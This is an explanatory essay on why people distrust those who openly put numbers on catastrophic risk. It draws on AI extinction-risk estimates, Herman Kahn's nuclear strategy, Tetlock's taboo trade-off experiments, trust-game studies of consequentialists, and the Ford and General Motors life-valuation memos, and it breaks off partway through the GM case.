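# The Public Cost of Explicit Expected-Value Reasoning about Catastrophe

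## What expected-value reasoning is and how it gets quoted

Expected-value reasoning is a way of judging a choice whose outcome is uncertain. It involves listing the possible outcomes, multiplying the probability of each by its value, and adding the products to get the expected value. Insurers and engineers routinely do this, as do people who study rare catastrophes such as nuclear war, pandemics and, lately, disasters involving artificial intelligence. Most of them publish a recommendation and leave the calculations in an appendix. Others use explicit expected-value reasoning, openly stating the probabilities, the values and the resulting trade-off, and several of them have drawn public anger for it.

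The recent cases mostly come from AI safety, the field of research that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Its members worry in particular about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many of them came to the field through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. People in these circles routinely discuss what risk of extinction would be worth taking, and for what, but newspaper readers who see such a remark may think the speaker is willing to gamble with the lives of the readers' children.

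### One sum, read in two directions

For outcomes 1 to n, with probabilities p and values v, the formula is:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives an example in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, where he explains why Jacob Tsimerman, who gave up research mathematics for AI safety straight after winning a Fields Medal, wanted other mathematicians to join him. Gowers wrote that if they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, that would surely be worth doing, since the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

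About 8.2 billion people are alive. In this example, each death counts as minus one and nothing else counts. We assume, as a starting point, that the chance of extinction by AI is 10 per cent, and that the mathematicians reduce it to 9.9 per cent.

Before: 0.100 × (−8.2 billion) + 0.900 × 0 = −820 million

After: 0.099 × (−8.2 billion) + 0.901 × 0 = −811.8 million

The difference is 8.2 million lives. The starting risk doesn't affect this figure, since a fall from 30 per cent would also save 0.001 × 8.2 billion. But this holds only if "0.1%" means a tenth of a percentage point. If it means a thousandth of the original risk, then 10 per cent falls to 9.99 per cent and the gain shrinks to 820,000 lives. Readers can work out from the answer which meaning Gowers had in mind, but not if they see only the first half of the sentence.

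The 8.2 million is an average over possible outcomes, and the effort doesn't save 8.2 million people in any of them. In 999 cases out of a thousand it makes no difference to whether humanity survives, and in the remaining one it saves everybody. The 0.1 is somebody's judgement, since there are no past human extinctions to count.

If cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth 8.2 million lives, the same calculation seems to justify any measure that achieves the cut and kills fewer than 8.2 million people. A measure certain to kill five million, for example, would have an expected gain of 3.2 million lives. Gowers proposed nothing of the kind; he was weighing the reduction in risk against some mathematicians' working time. But his argument uses the same multiplication, which offends people when it is used to justify deaths.

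The backward reading requires three premises that the forward reading does not. The first is that killing five million people is no worse than failing to save five million. This is roughly consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged only by their consequences, of which utilitarianism is the best-known form. The second is that the estimated 0.1-point reduction is about as reliable as the figure of five million deaths. If the true reduction is 0.05 points, the expected gain is 4.1 million lives, and the measure would be expected to kill more people than it saves. The third is that the same reduction can't be achieved with less harm. Someone can reject any of these premises and still agree with Gowers that the mathematicians should get to work.

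### Why the price offends

A sacred value is one, such as human life, that a community believes should not be exchanged for ordinary goods. Weighing it against an ordinary good, such as a child's life against money, is a taboo trade-off. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, proposed an explanation of why people react so badly to this. In their theory, people run their relationships on four models: communal sharing, ranking by authority, matching like for like, and market pricing. Trade-offs within one model are fairly easy, but trade-offs between models have no agreed exchange rate, and people react worst when someone applies market pricing to something that a family or community holds in common.

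Their theory holds that the estimate itself gives offence, before anyone acts on it, and this is the part that matters most for quotation. A person who works out what a friendship is worth in money has shown that he isn't much of a friend. They write that "to compare is to destroy." In 1997 they had only pilot data for the claim about outrage, which Tetlock's later experiments tested properly.

A tragic trade-off weighs one sacred value against another, such as one life against another. The backward reading of Gowers's sum is tragic because there are lives on both sides. Statements about AI are often harder to classify, because they weigh a risk of extinction against both cures for diseases, which save lives, and wealth, which is an ordinary good. A quotation that leaves out the cures can therefore turn a tragic trade-off into a taboo one, even if the numbers stay the same.

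Another common term, p(doom), is a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe, but people use it differently. Gowers used "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI, and remarked that a 30 per cent chance of it within five years is not an extreme position in some circles. Someone else may include a future in which people survive but permanently lose control, may estimate the risk over this whole century, or may assume that nobody slows down AI development. Two people who both answer "10 per cent" may therefore be estimating different things.

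### Herman Kahn's table

The trouble is older than AI. Herman Kahn was a physicist who became a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded by the US Air Force. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) set out to show that "disasters come in very different sizes", as a sympathetic Hoover Institution summary put it. One of its tables listed postwar states by number of dead, from two million upwards. Edmund Levin noted its heading, "Tragic But Distinguishable Postwar States", in *Nuclear Philosopher* (2005), his Washington Examiner review of Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi's study of Kahn. Kahn's practical point was that preparation could lead to a less deadly outcome in the table. He wrote that the right measures might keep casualties between 2 and 20 million when they would otherwise reach 50 to 100 million.

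In his review, James Newman, a mathematician and an editor of *Scientific American*, wondered whether Herman Kahn really existed and called the book "a moral tract on mass murder". He also accused Kahn of "bloodthirsty irrationality", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue*. Four years after the book came out, Stanley Kubrick made *Dr. Strangelove*, which includes lines taken directly from it.

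Kahn did not soften his approach in the popular version, *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962). In a chapter reprinted as *In Defense of Thinking* (1962), he asked how many million American lives a president would risk in various crises, and whether it was all right to risk a billion people but not three billion. He was tempted to answer critics who complained of icy rationality with "Would you prefer a warm, human error?" He compared himself to the author of a surgical textbook, whom nobody expects to caption a picture "a particularly deplorable tumor".

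Kahn left the moral language out on purpose. In a letter headed *On Thermonuclear War*, which a journal printed in October 1961, he explained that his first readers were professionals and that stressing moral revulsion would have made his arguments less persuasive to them. This is a decent reason, but the book sold 30,000 copies in hardcover, and most of the buyers can't have been strategists.

It is hard to say how much all this harmed Kahn, because nobody measured it. He became a celebrity, co-founded the Hudson Institute and kept publishing work, including a 44-rung ladder of escalation. He also became permanently associated with Dr. Strangelove.

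### How a quotation loses its context

A stripped quotation repeats the words accurately but omits the hypothetical, assumption or comparison that their meaning depended on. There are four common ways to produce one, and later quotations of Kahn illustrate most of them.

- The hypothetical becomes a plan. Kahn described a Doomsday Machine that would destroy the world automatically if anyone attacked the United States. He called it the ideal deterrent for someone who really believed in "massive retaliation", the Eisenhower administration's policy, which he thought crazy. Take away the "if you believe" and he becomes a man who wanted one built.
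- The assumption disappears. Kahn wrote that a nuclear war would not rule out "normal and happy lives" for most survivors, given adequate preparations, by which he meant a huge civil defence programme that the country did not have. He knew how numbers get read. In a preface that Wohlstetter reprinted in *Herman Kahn* (2010), he defended them as the only accurate way to communicate even an intuition, and said he had taken care to write "could", "may" and "about". Those are the first words to go.
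- The comparison is dropped. Arms Control Wonk's *Its only 20 million killed …* (2004) quoted Kahn's passage with both ranges in it, 2 to 20 million and 50 to 100 million. The headline had room for only one number, and a headline travels further than the paragraph under it.
- A personal guess becomes an institution's finding. Anyone who works for a well-known organisation and gives his own estimate runs this risk, as Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic did in September 2026. With Kahn it went the other way. Fred Kaplan, in a passage that Wang (2014) quotes in *Herman Kahn and the Bomb*, wrote that Kahn's specialty was to put RAND's conventional wisdom as outrageously as possible. The institution's ordinary view became one man's monstrosity.

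Some damage happens without any quotation. The Japan Times' *Strangelove encounters of a mad scientist kind* (2005) had Kahn speaking of "tolerable levels of victims" in the tens of millions, though the word he put over his own table was "tragic". "Tolerable" misreports the table but comes fairly close to his argument. Louis Menand, whom Wang also quotes, explained that for Kahn a threat of nuclear war deters nobody unless Americans believe they could survive the war on terms they could accept. An enemy who thinks they would not tolerate twenty million deaths will treat the threat as a bluff.

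So one has to separate stripped quotation from accurate quotation of a view that people reject on its merits. The way to do it is to put the missing words back and see whether the objection goes away. Some objections to Kahn survive this easily. William Lee Miller, the critic whom Kahn was answering in 1961, had read him with care, defended him against people who blamed him for the world he described, and still found the book amoral. Ghamari-Tabrizi admired his courage and thought it folly to play down the scientific uncertainty about life after a nuclear war. (Levin, in the Washington Examiner, thought this unfair, since Kahn admitted the uncertainties so freely that one sometimes wondered whether his analysis meant anything.)

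Another objection on the merits is that Kahn's ranges give the deaths if a war happens, but expected deaths also depend on the probability of war. Cutting the dead from 80 million to 20 million lowers expected deaths only if the shelters, and the boldness that comes with them, raise the probability of war less than fourfold. Kaplan reported that Kahn thought good civil defence made it healthy to go to the brink now and then. Kahn would answer that credible threats make war less likely. This is a disagreement about a probability, and restoring the context of his quotations won't settle it.

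Other readers object to the calculation itself, so giving them the full table doesn't help. Kahn complained that much of the criticism was about whether anyone should have written such a book, rather than whether he was right.

### Two questions, and what would answer them

An angry reception is weak evidence that explicit reasoning harms the speaker. Newman may have hated Kahn's conclusions or his jokes, and might have hated them just as much without the numbers. People also remember the calculations that caused outrage, and nobody keeps a list of those that passed without comment. Good evidence would hold the decision fixed and vary how openly the reasoning is stated. For example, an experimenter can show one group of readers a choice with the reasoning spelled out, show another group the same choice without it, and ask both how much they trust the person who made it. Outside the laboratory,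 useful evidence would include a verdict, a lost post, withdrawn funding, or a shift in opinion surveys taken before and after, preferably compared with the case of someone who said the same thing vaguely and avoided these consequences. The benefits of explicit reasoning should be counted too. Bertrand Russell, a critic of nuclear strategy, remarked that Kahn had shown very well why nobody should ever fight a nuclear war.

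Public disapproval of explicit expected-value reasoning may make the field vaguer. A statement is vague if readers can't recover any probability, outcome or price from it. "AI poses serious risks" is vague, while "between 1 and 50 per cent by 2050, counting only extinction" is very uncertain but not vague. Fiske and Tetlock expected officials who have to make taboo trade-offs to obscure them, pass the buck or put them off, and thought that reasoning openly would probably serve them worst. In 1962 Kahn described a longer feedback loop. When people call every attempt at detachment callous, specialists withdraw to private discussion, and the public grows more innocent and so is more easily outraged the next time it overhears them.

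Kahn himself is a counterexample, since he became more outspoken. Evidence for a whole field would need to show the same people or organisations giving fewer recoverable numbers in public over the years, along with some sign that fear of the reaction was the reason. Such signs could include a gap between their public statements and their answers to anonymous surveys, a change soon after a particular scandal, or people admitting it. Without them, the drop could just as well be due to lawyers, or to researchers becoming less sure.

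## Experiments on taboo trade-offs and on trust in people who calculate

Philip Tetlock tested the theory three years after he and Fiske published it. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports five experiments, two of them about putting a price on something sacred. The better known of the two keeps the decision the same and varies how the decider reached it, so it comes close to showing whether weighing a life against money is enough by itself to harm the decider's reputation. The other shows who takes offence, and at what.

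In one study, researchers recruited 127 undergraduates between 1991 and 1994 from campus political groups ranging from the Libertarian Party to the Socialist Workers Party, and could firmly classify 90 of them as libertarians, liberals, conservatives or socialists. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as food, a house and a lawyer's services, and nine that put a price on something sacred, including votes, human organs, adoption rights for orphans and a substitute to serve one's jail sentence. A score from 1 to 7 combined their anger, their opinion of anyone who would permit the deal, and their wish to avoid such a person. The ordinary purchases scored 2.68 and the taboo ones 4.48. Libertarians hardly minded the taboo purchases, and socialists disliked even some of the ordinary ones.

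The researchers also looked for what they called moral cleansing, in which people reaffirm a value after encountering an affront to it. They asked the students how willing they would be to campaign against a fictitious ballot proposition to legalise the buying and selling of adoption rights. Half answered before reading the list of taboo deals and half afterwards. Among liberals and conservatives, willingness averaged about 4.4 for those who answered before reading the list and 5.6 for those who answered after. Tetlock and his colleagues acknowledged a more mundane explanation, that the list may have made the sale of babies seem like a real political threat.

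Students also judged a bystander, a member of the student government who refused to oppose funding for a campus group. He refused even though the group had invited a speaker who wanted to sell parentless children to the highest responsible bidder. Students who felt more outrage at the taboo deals tended to think worse of this person, but the correlations were modest (0.29 and 0.36). If the result carries over, a person who says something outrageous about risk harms the reputations of his colleagues and employer, but less than his own.

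### The administrator who thought too long

In the other experiment, 228 people each read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who manages health care at a major hospital. In the taboo versions, he can save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant, but the operation will cost a million dollars that the hospital could spend on better equipment and on salaries to recruit talented doctors. In the tragic versions, there is one liver for two boys, Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old. Some readers learned that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others that he found it very difficult and needed much time and thought. The story ended with Robert either saving Johnny or not saving him.

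Readers rated the decision on seven-point scales. The outrage score averages six of these ratings, including how bad, foolish, immoral and disgusting the decision was. The punishment score averages ratings of whether Robert should lose his job, whether he should be punished, and whether the reader would end a friendship with him over the decision.

| Robert's choice | Outrage, slow | Outrage, quick | Punishment, slow | Punishment, quick |
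|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money or Johnny: kept the money | 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Money or Johnny: saved Johnny | 3.4 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Two boys: saved the other boy | 3.3 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Two boys: saved Johnny | 3.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 3.3 |

The most important comparison is in the second row, where Johnny gets his liver at the same price whether Robert decides quickly or slowly. Outrage rose from 1.5 to 3.4 when Robert took a long time, and the wish to punish him nearly doubled. Long deliberation over a taboo trade-off therefore makes people think worse of the decider, even when he does what almost everyone wants. When Robert had to choose between two boys, readers instead thought worse of him if he decided quickly, and they didn't care which boy he saved.

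The harm from hesitating is limited, however. The Robert who saved Johnny after long thought scored about the same as the Robert who thought long about choosing between two boys, whom readers regarded as conscientious. He scored worse than the Robert who saved Johnny quickly, whose score was nearly perfect, but readers saw Robert as a villain only when he kept the money. Keeping the money added 2.3 points of outrage if he decided slowly and 3.6 if he decided quickly, whereas slowness added 1.9 points when he saved Johnny and 0.6 when he didn't. Someone who weighs something sacred in public and reaches an unpopular conclusion will probably be judged more harshly for the conclusion than for the weighing.

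Tetlock and his colleagues measured moral cleansing by asking readers whether they would volunteer for a campaign to increase organ donations. Willingness was 5.3 when Robert had saved Johnny after a slow decision, almost the same as when he had decided slowly and kept the money (5.4), but only 4.2 when he had saved Johnny quickly. The researchers guessed, after seeing the data, that readers could not justify much anger at a man who did the right thing, but felt that he had nearly chosen the money and might do so next time.

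This experiment may not test how people react to calculation. The slow version differs from the quick one in two ways, since Robert takes longer and finds the choice harder. He never names a price for a life or a probability that the transplant will work, and he may have spent the time on something other than calculating. Someone who calculated quickly and saved the child would presumably count as quick. The readers also had to treat the hospital's alternative as money, although equipment and good doctors save patients too.

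### Why hesitation offends, and when people let it pass

Fiske and Tetlock thought the difficulty of comparing unlike things could not explain the anger, since people compare apples with oranges in supermarkets without shame. They argued that the comparison itself damages the value. If so, Robert's long deliberation is already a small betrayal, whatever its outcome.

Treating something that normally has a price as though a family or community shared it bothers people much less than putting a price on something normally shared, and can even seem nice. Because Fiske and Tetlock's four models of relationship have no higher model above them, nobody can calculate which one should apply. Cultures settle this by custom, and political movements fight over it. Libertarians extend market pricing further than most people do, which fits their calm about selling votes.

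Fiske and Tetlock expected people facing a new problem, for which there is no custom yet, to compare it to something familiar. Much of the trouble with talk about extinction may come from people making different comparisons. A speaker who calls a risk worth taking may be thinking of vaccine approval or bridge design, while the listener may be thinking of a stranger gambling with her family's lives.

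The idea that a sacred value rules out bargaining also explains why an easy choice should look virtuous to observers. Hanselmann and Tanner proposed in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that moral values can make a choice easier, since a person who holds a value sacred refuses to trade it and has nothing left to decide. In their two experiments, how hard people found a choice and how bad it made them feel followed different patterns across taboo, tragic and routine trade-offs. If a committed person finds the choice easy, an observer can take Robert's difficulty as evidence that he isn't committed.

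Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reported that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody reframes it as routine or tragic. Robert's defenders could say, for example, that a million dollars' worth of equipment would save other children. He would then be choosing between patients, and readers would probably respect him for taking his time. This reframing is honest if the money does buy equipment that saves children, because it then supplies a fact that the story left out. If the money goes on salaries and little else, the reframing is one of the tactics that Fiske and Tetlock (1997) described for hiding a trade-off. The same test applies to people who defend the risks of AI by pointing to the diseases it may cure.

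Many people still oppose a taboo trade after their stated objections have been answered. *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post that first appeared on the economics site Econlib, summarises a chapter in which Tetlock asked people about markets for organs and adoption rights. About 90 per cent opposed them, mostly because the rich would get the organs and the babies, the poor would sell out of desperation, and other solutions might exist. He then asked them to suppose that the poor had vouchers, that everyone had a high guaranteed income, and that every non-market method had failed. Sixty per cent were still opposed. Answering the stated objections therefore won over about a third of the objectors, and the rest either had other reasons or objected without needing a reason.

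The same chapter describes an experiment closer to public speech than the one about Robert's hospital. Tetlock sorted students into pro-choice, pro-life and ambivalent groups and showed them politicians defending a position on abortion in different ways. Some politicians denied that there was any trade-off, some admitted one and said they were unsure of the right answer, and some granted that both sides had legitimate concerns and gave philosophical grounds for leaning one way. The more complex the reasoning, the less the politician's own side trusted and respected him, which Tetlock called the "traitor" effect. The other side gave him no credit for fairness, and only the deeply ambivalent students liked the complex reasoning.

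This complicates any simple rule drawn from the hospital experiment. Abortion sets one sacred value against another, so by such a rule people should respect a politician who deliberates over it. But abortion is a partisan issue, unlike the choice between the two sick boys. Once an audience has taken sides, conceding a point to the other side looks like disloyalty, even when the trade-off is tragic. An AI safety researcher who tells worried colleagues that some risk of catastrophe might be worth accepting is in much the same position as a pro-life politician who makes a concession on abortion.

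### What people do with their own money

People risk nothing by giving a rating, so later researchers asked them to put up money. *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) used a familiar ethical puzzle in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a very large stranger off a footbridge into its path. The participants, Americans working on Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, saw how two other people had answered. One would push the man because it is better to save five lives than one. The other refused because "killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences". The first answer is consequentialist, and the second is characteristic of deontology, the family of moral theories in which duties and rights can forbid an act whatever its results.

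Participants then played a trust game with these people. The player receives some money, at most 30 cents in the version with stated stakes, and sends any part of it to a partner. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the partner returns as much as he likes. Sending a lot makes sense only if you expect a fair share back. Everett and his colleagues varied the dilemma from study to study, and the table gives the average share of their money that participants sent.

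| Dilemma | Sent to the partner who refused to kill | Sent to the partner who would kill |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man off the footbridge (hypothetical money) | 63% | 40% |
| Push the man off the footbridge (real money) | 59% | 40% |
| Drop the man through a trapdoor | 67% | 56% |
| Divert the trolley onto a track with one worker | 53% | 59% |
| Stab a trapped soldier who begs his troop not to leave him to be tortured | 51% | 64% |

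Distaste for physical assault can't fully explain the penalty, since nobody touches the victim in the trapdoor case. The penalty disappeared in the case where the trolley is diverted, although that also kills one to save five. (The six-point difference in favour of the consequentialist was not statistically significant.) Everett and his colleagues concluded that people are wary of someone who would use a person as a mere means, as the man on the bridge is used to stop the trolley. The worker on the side track isn't used this way, because the rescue would work just as well without him. The soldier seems to want to die, so killing him respects his wishes.

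This already tells against the idea that people simply dislike arithmetic. If they did, they would have punished the consequentialist at the switch too.

One of the studies adapts Tetlock's test of hesitation. Each of 292 participants read about a partner who had found the footbridge decision either very easy or very difficult. Participants thought a consequentialist partner less immoral if he had found it difficult, as Tetlock's participants had with Robert and the two boys, but they did not send him significantly more money. People may therefore judge an expert less harshly if he describes how heavily a trade-off weighs on him, without trusting him more.

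A weakness of the design is that it never separates the verdict from the reasoning. The partner who counts lives would also push a man to his death, and either could lower participants' trust. Measuring the effect of the reasoning alone would require a partner who counts lives but refuses to push the man.

### Replications, and one that went the other way

The basic result has held up in the footbridge dilemma. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, lists one replication, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017, which clearly confirmed that people trust deontologists more in such games. Everett and his colleagues had also repeated their own real-money study with 740 people, and found a large difference in rated trust in the footbridge dilemma and almost none in the switch dilemma.

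Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) used a different dilemma in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted the design before anyone collected data. Participants imagined a military hospital where gas is leaking into a room with three or ten patients. The ventilation system can clear the gas, but will blow it into a room with a single soldier. The researchers wrote 32 versions, varying, among other things, whether the gas was deadly or only agonising and whether the rescue required the soldier's presence. Each participant played trust games with eight partners, four of whom would sacrifice the soldier.

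Most of the participants would have sacrificed the soldier as well, and overall they trusted the utilitarian partners more, but this depended on whether they agreed with the partner's choice. The researchers estimated that people who favoured the sacrifice sent about 2.7 more credits, out of 10, to a partner who agreed with them than to one who refused, and that people who opposed it sent the utilitarian about 1.5 credits fewer. The features of the story made little difference by comparison. People trusted utilitarians somewhat more when ten patients were at stake rather than three. Whether the soldier was a means to the rescue had no detectable effect, although the 2016 explanation had centred on that distinction.

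The study is limited by its use of a single basic dilemma, and 470 of the 1,400 participants failed its quality checks, mostly because of one confusing question (including everyone doesn't change the conclusions). But the researchers found the same split in a pilot study that used the footbridge dilemma, and noted that it also appears in later work by Everett's group. The split had mostly failed to appear in 2016, when consequentialists had no clear favourite and some of them preferred to deal with a deontologist.

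Judging by these experiments, people seem mainly to trust those who reach the same verdict they would. Most people wouldn't push a man off a bridge to save more lives, so on average they distrust someone who would. Where most people accept the sacrifice, someone who counts lives may be trusted more. People may also lose some trust in anyone who treats others as tools, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looked in 2016.

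### Harm for the greater good, and concern for everyone

Trolley problems test only one part of consequentialism, the willingness to harm some people to help a larger number, which psychologists call instrumental harm. The other part, impartial beneficence, means counting everyone's welfare equally, including that of strangers and foreigners. Many people who would never push someone off a bridge to stop a trolley admire a person who gives most of his salary to the distant poor. The distinction matters for effective altruists because they are known for both.

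Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, examined instrumental harm and impartial beneficence separately in four studies with 2,086 people. Participants had less trust in people who endorsed instrumental harm. Endorsing impartial beneficence made someone less appealing as a friend or spouse, but not as a political leader. A likely reason is that people want a spouse to put their own child ahead of a stranger's, but want a health minister to be impartial.

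*Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett, Colombatto and colleagues, 2021), the largest test, surveyed 23,929 people in 22 countries in November and December 2020 about dilemmas that governments were facing in the pandemic. Three dilemmas concerned instrumental harm: whether to give scarce ventilators to the young first, whether to consider lifting lockdowns for the sake of general well-being, and whether to make people carry tracing devices. The other two concerned impartial beneficence: whether a country should keep its medicines and its protective equipment or send them where people needed them most. Participants read a leader's position with a sentence or two of justification. They then rated how much they trusted the leader, or voted on which leader would handle a group's donation to UNICEF, knowing that the winner could embezzle part of it, and thousands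 did both.

Leaders who endorsed instrumental harm lost trust, and leaders who endorsed impartial beneficence gained it, in both the ratings and the votes. The study was also a registered report and covered people on six continents, where earlier studies had relied on a handful of Western countries. The distinction between these two parts of consequentialism is therefore one of the most secure findings in this literature.

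The distinction between impartial beneficence and instrumental harm also applies to statements about catastrophe. "We should spend more to protect people who are not yet born" is impartial beneficence carried very far. "A one per cent chance of killing everyone is acceptable if the benefits are large enough" is closer to instrumental harm, since some people impose the risk on others who have not agreed to it. Both statements can follow from the same expected-value formula, but an audience could easily like the first and be repelled by the second.

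### Is the distrust reasonable?

There is a good case that outrage at taboo trade-offs is reasonable, though psychologists sometimes write as though it were a failure of reasoning. Daniel Kahneman made this case to Molly Crockett, one of the 2016 researchers, in a conversation Edge published as *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*. He said that if he were a consequentialist, she couldn't trust him, because in some circumstances he might decide to break the rule in his dealings with her. Crockett replied that she can't see inside his head, so she has to infer what he values from his judgements.

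Robert's hesitation, or lack of it, may indicate the most he would pay to save a child. If he agonises over a million dollars, his maximum is probably near a million. If he doesn't hesitate, it is probably well above that. The next child may need two million, so a mother choosing a hospital has a sound reason to prefer the Robert who decides quickly, though both versions of him saved Johnny.

"Cooperating without looking", a game-theory model that Everett and colleagues cited in 2016, shows why people may distrust a partner who calculates. Suppose you gain 10 each time a partner keeps his word and lose 100 when he breaks it, and one time in ten he faces a strong temptation to break it. A partner who never looks at the temptation is worth 10 to you each time. A partner who always looks, and gives in only when the temptation is strong, is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average, so you are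 better off without him even though he keeps his word nine times out of ten. Refusing to look can also benefit the partner, as long as continuing the partnership is worth more to him than the average temptation he forgoes. Neither side then gains by changing its behaviour. David Pizarro, who worked with Everett on the 2016 research, said in a press release on Newswise that we want partners who are loyal "even when the mathematics of doing so don't necessarily work out".

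If this is why people distrust calculators, calculators themselves should prefer to deal with people who don't calculate. The hypothetical trust game in 2016 showed signs of this. Participants who would push the man expected a deontologist to return more money than a fellow consequentialist would, and 35 per cent of those who thought pushing "not at all wrong" would still have chosen a deontologist as their partner. But in the gas-leak study the utilitarians clearly preferred each other, which looks more like people simply favouring those who share their views.

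It also matters whether the distrust is accurate. Everett and his colleagues cited work by Kahane and others, who found that people who readily endorse sacrificing one person for many are also less averse to harming others in everyday life, when no greater good is involved. That supports distrust of people who give such answers, but not of calculation itself. Other evidence suggests that answers to dilemmas reveal little about conduct. In *Moral Decision-Making During COVID-19*, neither kind of utilitarian belief predicted whether people followed the government's pandemic rules, in the spring of 2020 or that autumn.

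Finally, the account predicts that people will distrust a leader whose calculation would leave them worse off, but the 22-country study counts against this prediction. Leaders who send home-produced medicine abroad during a pandemic leave less of it for their own citizens, yet in the study such leaders gained trust. Voters may simply have thought these leaders would handle UNICEF's money well, but the leaders also received higher trust ratings. Participants seem to have judged a leader's general decency as well as their own prospects under him.

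So the distrust is partly reasonable. It makes most sense when the speaker has power over the listener and his words show that he would use it to impose harm if he calculated that the benefits were greater. This describes the head of a company that is building a dangerous technology, but not a researcher who estimates the risk that other people are creating, because estimating a risk doesn't show a willingness to impose it.

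### From the vignette to extinction

Nobody in these experiments discusses extinction, and their situations differ considerably from that of an expert who does. Robert and the trolley bystanders know exactly what will happen, so their choices involve values but no probabilities, whereas an expert on extinction supplies mostly rough probabilities.

One of Tetlock's other experiments from 2000 does show that people can take offence at a probability. Students read about an insurance executive who found that houses in some towns suffered fire or break-ins ten times as often as elsewhere. When the story added that the risky towns were 85 per cent Black, racial liberals became the strongest supporters of charging every town the same price. They mostly did not dispute the figures, but said that the company should not use them, whether or not they were true. But they objected to how using the figures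 would affect a particular group of people, and an estimate that everyone may die does not single out any group.

The audience's position differs too. Readers of Johnny's story were never in danger themselves, while everyone who reads that an expert would accept a 1 per cent risk of extinction is among those at risk. That ought to make the reaction stronger than in the laboratory. Other differences should make it weaker. An experimenter removes almost everything from the scene except the taboo, whereas a real speaker has a record, a job and perhaps a likeable manner, and most readers will forget the remark within days. The experimenters took their ratings within minutes and used very small sums of money, so they could not see whether distrust lasts or whether anyone loses a job because of it.

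Still, they give some idea of which remarks are likely to lose the speaker trust. Bostyn and his colleagues suggested that policymakers who side with the majority will probably avoid the distrust that utilitarians face. Nearly everyone is against extinction, so Gowers should be able to multiply 0.1 per cent by the world's population in public without losing trust, as long as he is recommending that mathematicians change jobs. Using the same multiplication to defend a gamble or violence exposes the speaker to the distrust people feel toward someone who would push the man off the footbridge.

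None of these experiments isolates the effect of the number itself by having the same person reach the same decision about the same catastrophe, once with the calculation written out and once without. Mock-jury studies of car makers come closer, since they show jurors a company's cost-benefit analysis. Another group of experiments compares numbers with words as ways of expressing uncertainty.

In their pandemic paper, Everett and colleagues advised leaders to think carefully before taking a public position on dilemmas that policy cannot resolve, because the resulting distrust might spread to more urgent messages, such as public health guidance. A prime minister can often follow that advice, but an expert on extinction has more difficulty because interviewers usually want to ask about the dilemma itself.

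## Car makers punished for calculating: the Ford Pinto, General Motors and mock juries

In 1973, engineers at Ford and General Motors (GM) wrote memos in which they valued a human life at $200,000. Lawyers suing the companies later obtained the memos. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury that had seen GM's memo ordered the company to pay $4.9 billion, then the largest personal-injury award in American history. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, the economist Kip Viscusi (2015) argued that juries had been punishing car makers for doing the calculation at all, not just for doing it badly. He had also tested the idea on mock jurors by varying the company's reasoning while keeping its decision the same.

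### Eleven dollars a car

In the Ford memo, E. F. Grush and C. S. Saunby compared the cost of a design change that would reduce fuel leaks with the deaths, injuries and fires it would prevent. The magazine Mother Jones (1977) printed their figures:

- Burn deaths: 180 × $200,000 = $36.00 million
- Serious burn injuries: 180 × $67,000 = $12.06 million
- Burned vehicles: 2,100 × $700 = $1.47 million
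- Total benefit: $49.53 million
- Cost: 12.5 million cars and light trucks × $11 = $137.5 million

The change would have cost nearly three times what it was worth, but that conclusion depends heavily on the value assigned to each death. With everything else the same, the change would break even at about $689,000 a death.

Most people who have heard of the memo think it records Ford's decision not to spend $11 on each Pinto, a cheap small car whose fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it. Gary Schwartz, a UCLA law professor, disputed this in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (Rutgers Law Review, 1991). He argued that Ford had prepared the analysis for the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which was considering a new rule. The analysis concerned fuel leaks in rollovers and covered vehicles of every make sold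 in the United States.

The memo's figures support Schwartz. They cover eleven million cars, roughly what all manufacturers sold in the country in a year, and they include light trucks, although the Pinto was a car. Mother Jones even printed the figures under a heading that named the rollover test. But the popular version persists. Viscusi explains in his text that the memo was about rollovers, yet he labels his table of its figures as calculations for the Pinto's tank.

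The lawsuit that made the Pinto infamous was about a rear-end collision. In 1972 a car hit a Pinto that had stopped on a freeway, and the crash and fire killed the driver and badly injured her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter rather than compensate. A judge later cut the sum to $3.5 million. According to Viscusi, lawyers used the rollover analysis in court to show that Ford was callous. But the plaintiffs' main claim was that Ford knew its tank and filler pipe were dangerous, which could be true whatever the memo was for. The memo's real purpose is a reason not to cite it as the price Ford put on Pinto drivers, but it is no reason to think the car was safer.

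A single technical word can hurt a company. In a later case over a burned Ford Mustang II, the court cited a company document that called a $2 million cost difference "marginal". Viscusi points out that economists use the word to mean "additional". But to a juror it would sound as though Ford thought the sum was trivial and still wouldn't spend it.

### Two dollars and forty cents

Edward Ivey, a young engineer in GM's Oldsmobile division, wrote the company's memo. According to Geistfeld in the New York University Law Review, Ivey's inputs were about 500 deaths a year from fires after collisions, each life valued at $200,000, and 41 million GM cars on the road.

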